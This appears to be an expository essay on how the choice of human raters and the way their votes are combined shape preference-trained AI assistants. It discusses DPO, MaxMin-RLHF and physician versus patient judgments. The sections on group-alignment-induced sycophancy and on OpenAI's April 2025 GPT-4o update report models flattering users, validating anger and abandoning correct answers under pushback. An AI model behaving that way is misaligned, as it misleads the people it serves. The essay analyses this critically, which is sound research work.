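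Training a policy to give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it makes more sense when raters disagree because they want different things than when some of them have a fact wrong. If 30% of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose of paracetamol, the policy shouldn't give that dose 30% of the time.

### Why real training misses the target

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' shares exactly, that all cautious answers score the same, and that training reaches its target. In practice, developers may stop early to keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Training also adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so it can't set the odds for each prompt separately. Both can leave the policy closer to its starting point than the formula predicts.

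The policy can favour cautious answers more strongly than in the example if five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If each of Group 1's raters independently chooses the cautious answer 55% of the time, the majority will choose it in 59% of pairs. With a β of 0.1, this raises the policy's share of cautious answers from 88% to 98%. This is one way a reward model's decisive scores on pairs that divide raters can affect the policy's behaviour.

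A policy can also write answers unlike any that the raters compared. Suppose raters compared only answers with one caveat to answers with none and slightly preferred the caveat, and the reward model learned to add 0.2 points for every caveat. An answer with five caveats would then score one point more than a plain one. With a β of 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting policy wrote plain answers 1,000 times as often as answers with five caveats, the trained policy would write five caveats about 22 times as often as none.

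How the developer runs the finished model also affects its behaviour. At a setting called temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next word, so one that only slightly favours a cautious opening will open cautiously every time.

### Seven models trained on different groups' ratings

An experiment with real ratings found much smaller differences than those in the example. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

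The 1,761 answers all responded to prompts related to gender, many of them hostile. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering, sometimes telling it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. On each quality, people disagreed in their ratings of about 85% of the answers.

Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, though their detailed results show that this figure refers to odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some level, a man has about a 45% chance. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were about 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones.

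The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as present or absent.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, from 3.4 to 5.0 points.

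The groups' models differed only on the quality they were trained on. For example, models trained on men's toxicity ratings and models trained on women's did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. But training on one quality can also change the other. In a separate test, training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, and training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by 14.6. Both groups' models may have changed by similar amounts on the second quality, which would keep the difference between them small.

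The conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than the liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. Generous raters may give good and bad answers similar ratings, which gives a model less to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini, which produced the scores, may rate emotional awareness more like the liberal and White participants. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time in a check of 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether conservative or Black participants would have agreed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models behave differently than that one set of models is more emotionally aware.

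### Who rated, and what the developer did with the ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied several technical choices, this time using the whole pool of raters. The table compares the effects of these choices with those of the rater groups.

| Comparison | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 3.5 points |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points |
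| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 4.4 points |
| Every rating or the majority's rating | Toxicity | 8.4 points |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 20.3 points |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 points |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 5.5 points |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. In this experiment, GRPO achieved far less than DPO, but different tuning might change the result.

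Ali and colleagues describe the technical effects as stronger than the demographic ones. This is clearly true of how they handled disagreement and of the choice between DPO and GRPO, but the rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of raters. The researchers created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so no rater used the two-point scale, and that version also had less data.

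The amount of data could also explain some of the difference between methods of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, whereas taking a majority vote left one for each of the 1,761 answers, and requiring unanimity left fewer still. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping every rating (24.2) and more than a majority vote (15.8). Averaging can preserve small differences in toxicity between answers that get the same majority rating, which seems to have helped.

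These findings suggest that a developer who changes both its raters and how it combines their ratings could easily mistake an effect of the combining method for an effect of the raters.

### How far the results apply to expert raters

This experiment grouped raters by demographics, and raters in the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learned from a mixture of opinions that leaned slightly one way. Experts who share a professional standard might agree more and change a model more, although the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed even less than these groups.

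The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of that comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that another 138 people would have produced the same difference. Training on two random halves of one group would show how much models can differ by chance, but none of the 17 training runs listed for each model used such a split.

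Men and women, or liberals and conservatives, are likely to disagree about hostile prompts on gender, so the gaps might be smaller for less contentious topics, such as boilers. Most of the models were also much smaller than those that companies offer to the public, and they had little or no safety training to keep their behaviour stable. A 4-point difference in these models could be larger or smaller in a commercial assistant.

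### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

Training on a group's opinions can also change behaviour that those opinions don't cover. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested whether such training makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. They adapted four open models to 13 American demographic groups in three ways, which gave 156 combinations. In 52, the model only received a line describing the user's group. The other 104 involved training, half with DPO and half with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the preferred replies.

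Zhao and colleagues built their training pairs from each group's answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys, and no one in the groups compared any replies. A language model turned each survey question into a message that a user might send, then wrote replies that argued for each possible answer. The preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected one argued for a different answer. Even if only 51% of a group gave the most common answer, every training pair favoured it, so the training data made narrow majorities look unanimous.

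The sycophancy tests did not name any group. In one, the models responded to Reddit posts by people the community judged to have behaved badly. A language model scored from 1 to 5 how strongly each response affirmed the poster, which the researchers call validation. In another, the models answered factual questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The table shows averages across the four models after DPO training. "Match" is how often the model favoured the group's most common answer to a new survey question.

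| Group | Match before training | Match after | Validation | Questions on which the model dropped a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 2.93 | 10% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 2.66 | 13% |
| High school or less | 39% | 45% | 2.72 | 13% |
| Some college | 41% | 48% | 2.82 | 13% |
| College degree | 40% | 48% | 2.84 | 11% |

The political groups' models and the education groups' models responded to different Reddit posts, so validation scores can't be compared between the two sets. Among the political groups, the same amount of training improved the models' match with Democrats about twice as much as their match with Republicans. The Democrats' models also affirmed the people who posted more and gave up fewer correct answers. Across all the groups, validation and the two measures of giving way under challenge varied more than chance would explain.

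Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. One post came from a father who had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Democrats' version of Llama-3.1-8B called him a concerned parent but questioned his decision. The Republicans' version supported his decision, but less warmly. A general tendency to agree wouldn't make the warmer response the more critical one. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have learned each group's views on family life and applied them to the post.

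Responses to the posts hedged less after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO, with average hedging scores of 1.9 and 3.3 out of 5, while the group of raters made no significant difference. This is probably because the researchers had asked for replies that took a side without hedging. Supervised fine-tuning copied that style from the preferred replies, whereas DPO learns from the differences between preferred and rejected replies, and neither kind hedged.

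Likewise, if every answer that human raters compared had two caveats, their preferences would give DPO little signal to change how many caveats the policy writes.

Ali and colleagues' models differed only on the quality they were trained on, while Zhao and colleagues' models also differed on behaviour outside the survey questions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Ali and colleagues tested only one other quality in each case and had far less data. Each political group in Zhao and colleagues' experiment supplied 28,170 training pairs, all built to favour a clear position. But Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so random variation in training could explain some of the differences between groups. Their models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

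### Policies trained on experts and on lay raters

Neither experiment compares experts with lay people. The education groups come closest, but a college degree isn't professional training in the subject of an answer, and the differences between the groups' gains were too small to separate from chance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, Chi and colleagues, and Findeis and colleagues compared experts' judgments with lay people's, but they didn't train policies on those judgments. We can therefore only infer from the earlier stages how much expertise changes a finished assistant.

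MultiPref already contains the data for a direct test. A developer could train several policies on the experts' choices and several on the crowdworkers', keeping the pairs, starting model and β the same. Comparing policies trained on two random halves of the experts' choices would show how much difference to expect by chance.

According to the formula, a small β would probably push both sets of policies towards longer answers. Larger differences should appear on pairs where most experts chose one answer and most crowdworkers chose the other. If the experts simply made more random choices, their score differences would be smaller, and their policies would stay closer to the starting point.

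### When users and expert testers pointed different ways

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind in April 2025, when deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It later described the decision in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to new models before release, felt its behaviour was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease and released the update on 25 April.

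The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and said that releasing it had been the wrong decision. The company believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small added reward can change behaviour substantially if β is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one, and that the two are equally likely before training. With a β of 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 5% of the time. If users' ratings add 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score, it scores 0.1 points above the honest one, and the policy gives it 73% of the time.

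The episode is limited evidence about expert and lay raters. OpenAI's testers were experts in how models behave, not in medicine or law, and they gave a general impression instead of choosing between pairs of answers. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of user ratings from the rest. The episode does show how user feedback can miss a problem, because a person who rates one pleasant answer can't see that the model agrees with everyone.

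### Do raters' dialects explain "delve"?

Raters may also influence which words a model uses. Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, and some commentators have suggested that these words are more common in the English spoken there. If so, chatbots would have picked up these words from raters whose dialect differs from that of users.

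Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this explanation. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also received further training, including DPO. The second version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the first, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing, it used 28 more often than the first. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as training to follow instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of people's preferences.

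The researchers then tested whether people prefer text with such words. They had Llama write many versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs in which the two versions were similar in length but one had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose the version they preferred. Quality checks removed nearly half of the participants. In the 4,039 remaining choices, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

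Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices, all from the same 30 pairs. Their second analysis allows for this, but the result they report is for a test of whether the share differs from zero, not from 50%. The share's standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a range of roughly 49% to 56%, so there could be no true preference.

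Even a real preference of 52.4% would explain only part of the change in Llama. It corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10, which would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 with a β of 0.1, far less than an 84-fold increase. Each pair also differed in several words, so the effect of any one word is probably smaller. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. They may have learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, though Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

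The experiment didn't directly test "delve", because the researchers removed every version that contained it or another of the most notorious AI words, in case people had turned against those words. It also included no raters from Britain or the United States, so it can't show whether dialect matters. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work hasn't confirmed the dialect explanation.

They also offer two explanations other than dialect. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary. Or raters from any country may take certain words as a sign of quality when they skim an unfamiliar text. It would help separate these explanations from dialect if younger and older people from several countries judged the same pairs, some in a hurry and some with time to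 read.

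## Deciding whose judgments to train on

A developer who knows that two groups of raters would train different assistants still has to decide which one to build. Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Most physicians prefer an answer that explains how ibuprofen can make some blood-pressure tablets less effective and covers the other risks, while most patients prefer "Yes, for a few days." Both groups are careful and consistent, so better quality checks won't determine whose judgments to train on.

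### What the raters are for

Coyne argues that the developer must first decide which of three roles the raters have. Raters who extend the developer's judgment apply its standards to cases it has no time to consider. Raters who supply evidence help it learn a fact or what a community believes and prefers. Raters with authority settle the matter because of who they are, like a small legislature, and the developer owes them some compliance even when it disagrees. Each role calls for different people and checks.

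| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Suitable check | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to judge as the developer would | Agreement with the developer's labels or with one another | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share on each side |
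| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Open to argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

How to settle the ibuprofen question depends on the raters' role. If their role is to extend the developer's judgment, the developer can pick the answer it wants and overrule whichever group disagrees. OpenAI treated InstructGPT's raters roughly this way. According to Coyne, it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff for hiring.

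The developer should listen to the physicians if it wants evidence about the drug interaction, and to patients if it wants to know what patients like to read. Neither group qualifies for the authority role as it stands, because physicians don't represent the people who will use the answer and patients from an online panel may not either. For that role, the developer would need to recruit a representative sample and agree in advance to accept the sample's decision.

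The physicians' preference also combines several judgments. They know the interaction is real. They may believe readers will notice and act on a long warning, a factual claim that a test on readers could check better than a vote among physicians. They also think the extra safety is worth the extra reading, which is a value judgment rather than a medical fact.

Coyne therefore recommends matching the raters' role to the question. Judging whether a dosage is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about community standards. An assistant's tone is mostly up to the developer. For political controversies, Coyne prefers giving raters authority, even on some questions that have a factual answer, because refusing to engage with them raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

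Some of the roles that raters can play are incompatible. For example, a developer can't consistently remove raters for disagreeing with its own labels and then claim that those who remain speak for the public. Coyne warns that such claims can make raters seem responsible for harms that are still the developer's responsibility.

### Three answers and several ways to choose

Adding a compromise answer makes the developer's options easier to compare. This answer says that taking ibuprofen for a few days is usually fine, but that it can make some blood-pressure tablets less effective, so the reader should check with a pharmacist. The scores here are invented.

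| Answer | Physicians' score | Patients' score | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% weight on patients | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Yes, with one warning | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Full list of risks | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3 |

Training only on physicians' choices produces an assistant that gives the full list, while training only on patients' choices produces one that gives the plain yes. Training on one group's choices is cheap and makes it clear whose standard the assistant follows. The case for it is strongest when only that group can detect a harm. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, for example, lay raters often failed to notice when chatbots endorsed mistaken beliefs.

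But a reward model trained on physicians' choices may learn to score long lists of risks highly even when the question is harmless. The members of a small panel may not even agree on a standard, and the three psychiatrists who rated disclaimers did not.

### Dividing the work

The developer can use both groups by asking each about what it knows best. Physicians can judge accuracy and sources, and patients can judge clarity and tone. If physicians reject the plain yes as unsafe and patients then choose between the other two answers, they pick the one with one warning.

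This is Coyne's main recommendation, though it requires separate instructions and checks for each quality. Coyne cites evidence that judging each quality separately works better than making one overall judgment. That evidence supports asking separate questions, but it doesn't show that different groups should answer them.

When the developer combines the judgments, the weight given to each quality can decide which answer wins. Suppose physicians rate the plain yes 4 for accuracy and the full list 9, while patients rate the plain yes 9 for clarity and the full list 5. If accuracy counts for 40% of the total and clarity for 60%, the plain yes wins by 7.0 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the full list wins by 7.0 to 6.5.

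Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle the weights. That may leave the same problem, since someone still has to decide which role applies to that question. With a minimum standard for accuracy, as in the example where physicians reject unsafe answers, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight but does have to decide how unsafe an answer must be to be rejected.

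### Pooling with stated weights

Pooling the groups' judgments gives each group a weight, as the boiler example showed. In the ibuprofen table, the full list wins if patients have less than 40% of the weight, the answer with one warning wins if they have between 40% and about 71%, and the plain yes wins if they have more. Stating the weight lets other people see how close the decision was.

A group's weight needn't match its number of raters. If 20 physicians and 80 patients each judge the same number of pairs, counting each physician's comparison 2.5 times and each patient's 0.625 times gives the groups equal influence. But any quirk in those 20 physicians' judgments also counts 2.5 times.

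In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured what can happen when a developer lets each group's size determine its influence. They trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences, then tested how often it predicted each group's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate all the raters.

| Ratio of first group to second | Accuracy for the first group | Accuracy for the second group |
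|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices to roughly the level of guessing. At ten to one, the model predicted the opposite of the minority's choice more than half the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a minimum for how far a policy trained on one pooled reward model falls short of the best policy for a given group:

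$$\text{shortfall} \geq C \times \varepsilon \times (1 - \eta)$$

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C depends on β and other details of the model. If the other terms stay the same, cutting a group's share from 50% to 10% raises the minimum by a factor of 1.8. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but no training method can make a single policy fully satisfy two groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt.

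### Protecting the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_g \left(\text{average of } r_g(y)\right) \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where r_g is the reward model for group g. At each step, training finds the group whose average score is lowest and adjusts the policy to raise it. In the ibuprofen table, this rule picks the answer with one warning, because its lower score is 6 and no other answer's lower score exceeds 3.

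The developer doesn't have to know who belongs to which group. It can start with two reward models, assign each rater to the model that better predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat. When GPT-4 simulated the raters, this procedure put every rater in the correct group after four rounds.

The researchers then trained policies based on Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The table shows how often each policy's answer won when GPT-4 judged by the second group's preferences.

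| Pair of groups | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, second group outnumbered 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin did 10 to 15 points better for the second group than the lopsided mix, and the first group's win rate stayed between 53.7% and 57.8% under all three methods. But an equal mix achieved about half to four-fifths of that gain, so a developer could get much of the benefit just by balancing the groups. The results come from only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both judged the answers and played the raters, though real physicians and patients would be less predictable.

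MaxMin also needs enough data from the group it protects. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks, and proposes learning features the groups have in common.

MaxMin also depends on where each group's scale starts. Subtracting 5 from every physician score in the ibuprofen table leaves the physicians' predicted choices unchanged. But their scores become −3, 2 and 4, and the full list now has the highest minimum, 3. Averaging still picks the same answer, because every answer's average falls by the same amount. A developer using MaxMin therefore needs a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the original model's answers.

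MaxMin does not account for why a group is dissatisfied. If a group scores an answer poorly because its members are wrong about a fact, the method will still train the policy to please them.

### Writing physicians' judgment down

Another option is to write the decision down as a rule, such as "mention an interaction if it would change what the reader should do", and have a named person or panel decide the hard cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for written rules. It describes the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. The drawback is that readers can still apply a rule differently even when it looks settled.

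HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how well physicians agree once their standards are written down. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model checks answers against these criteria.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 shared criteria. Nearly every case was judged by two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

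Very little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study used a five-point scale and differed much more in overall strictness. Yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for leniency, though Borgohain and Mariathas caution that such criteria may also hide differences a finer scale would show.

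Physicians disagreed least about hedging, splitting on 19.2% of cases, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking more context. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a written standard for caveats, but it shows only that physicians could tell whether an answer met the standard, and patients might still want a different one.

Missing information caused more disagreement than unsettled medicine did. Physicians had separately labelled the questions by type of uncertainty. Raters split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant details. The ibuprofen question, for example, doesn't say which tablets the person takes or whether they have kidney disease, so two physicians may picture different patients and give different verdicts.

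Filling such gaps would leave most of the disagreement in place, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so it isn't clear how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

Anyone who writes criteria must also decide how to combine them into a score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a newer test with 2,500 Chinese clinical cases and 30 physician-approved criteria for each, contrasts its scoring with HealthBench's. HealthBench lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, while ClinConsensus requires an answer to meet enough criteria together. A clear, friendly answer that omits a drug interaction could get a respectable score on HealthBench but fail on ClinConsensus.

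### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI has also tested its written rules, the Model Spec, against public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They largely agreed on honesty and humility, including when to express uncertainty. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

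The 80% may overstate how much the public agrees with the Spec's principles. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text. The participants also ranked answers without reading the Spec, and they had to know how to read English.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and, after internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences but had no authority. OpenAI had reasons for keeping the final decision, including risks that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. It was open about keeping that decision, so it avoided the false claim of public authority that Coyne warns against.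 But it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, asked people for their reasons and published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts from the earlier study. Participants rated pre-written criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One version of the collection keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. For example, for a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The other version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

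The full version multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 ratings therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so any criterion a participant added had only one rating. The formula thus favours the pre-written criteria, though stating the weight at least lets readers see this.

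In a test with new answers, the short and full versions both picked the answer that an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, and both matched the crowd's overall ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. But Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects dominant views. A developer who checked only predictive accuracy wouldn't notice that minority views were missing from the short version.

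Other researchers are working on how to write such rules fairly. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to generate a model's written principles from people's reasons and values as well as their choices.

### Adapting to the user

A model that adapts to its user could give a nurse the full list of risks and a patient the answer with one warning. Reward models that predict a range of scores could help by identifying answers that people are likely to rate differently.

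The model still has to work out what each user wants. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that puts guesses about a user's preferences into plain language. For example, after someone chooses between two films, it might display the guess that they love emotional stories, which they can confirm or correct. In experiments on films and on moral dilemmas, each with about 450 people, these corrections improved predictions of later choices.

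The method may work less well for chatbots. The qualities it found accounted for roughly 14–17% of the variation among films, wines and moral dilemmas but only 6% among chatbot answers. Neither experiment tested the method on chatbot answers.

Adaptation works best for matters of taste. A patient who always picks the shortest answer may train the model to omit a warning he needs, without his knowing. A developer can limit this risk by requiring some warnings for everyone. Training on a group's opinions can also change how readily a model agrees with users, as the experiments with demographic groups suggested. The developer still has to choose a default for new users, for whom it has no data.

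### Should experts overrule users?

The main argument for deferring to physicians is that they see harms patients miss. A patient who has never heard of a drug interaction can't consider it when choosing an answer. But a physician can know about a harm without knowing how much reading or worry a patient should accept to avoid it. Physicians may also overestimate a drug's danger because they treat the people it injures and rarely hear from those who took the same drug without trouble.

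Patients also know things about harm, such as which warnings they skip and which ones have frightened them into stopping a medicine they needed. Coyne argues that those affected are sometimes best placed to anticipate a harm, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see things that outsiders can't.

The other argument for training on patients' judgments is that patients live with the consequences. This is a better reason to defer to the user than to the rater, who may have neither a sore back nor kidney disease and may lose nothing by choosing the plain yes. Patients also haven't accepted a risk if nobody told them about it. And the consequences sometimes affect other people, as when unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria.

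A developer can test part of this dispute by telling patients about the interaction and asking them to choose again. If most switch to an answer with a warning, the physicians had anticipated what informed patients would want. If most still choose the plain yes, the physicians would have to argue for protecting patients from a risk they understand and accept. The explanation can bias the result by making the risk sound trivial or terrifying, so both groups should approve it.

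People may also defer to relevant experience without being told whose experience matters. *What are human values* (2024) asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to three divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice, and which of those values were wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought abortion advice, often ranked highest, although the researchers hadn't named any experts. About 89% of participants considered the result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. However, the trial concerned values, and popular agreement is a poor way to settle factual questions, such as whether two drugs interact.

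For medical answers, the best arrangement is probably to let physicians reject answers that omit a serious danger and let informed patients choose among the rest. Physicians should have to name the danger and estimate how likely it is; otherwise, they could reject every answer except the full list. This veto is harder to justify in subjects where experts disagree about what counts as harm, as the psychiatrists did. Either way, the developer remains responsible for the assistant because it chose the raters and the rule.

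### A procedure for a divided team

A team whose two groups disagree could proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at more votes, write down what each judgment is for: applying the team's own standard, finding a fact, learning a preference or making a binding decision.
2. Confirm the disagreement on the same pairs, with the same instructions and some repeated pairs. Add details that the prompts lack, such as which tablets the person takes.
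3. Give both groups the facts that either one relied on, and have them choose again. Count how many people switch.
4. Split what remains by quality. Give factual questions to the people with the relevant knowledge, and questions of clarity and tone to likely users.
5. Choose a rule or a set of weights for the conflicts that are left, and calculate how far the weights would have to move to change the winning answer.
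6. Train the model, then have new members of each group judge its answers. Report their results separately, and set a date to review the decision.

The team should keep every individual vote, along with the rater's group and the version of the instructions. It should also record how it recruited raters, whom it excluded, who set the weights, what information raters received before choosing again, and the reason each time someone overruled a group. Anyone who doubts the decision can then recalculate it with different weights and see which answers change.
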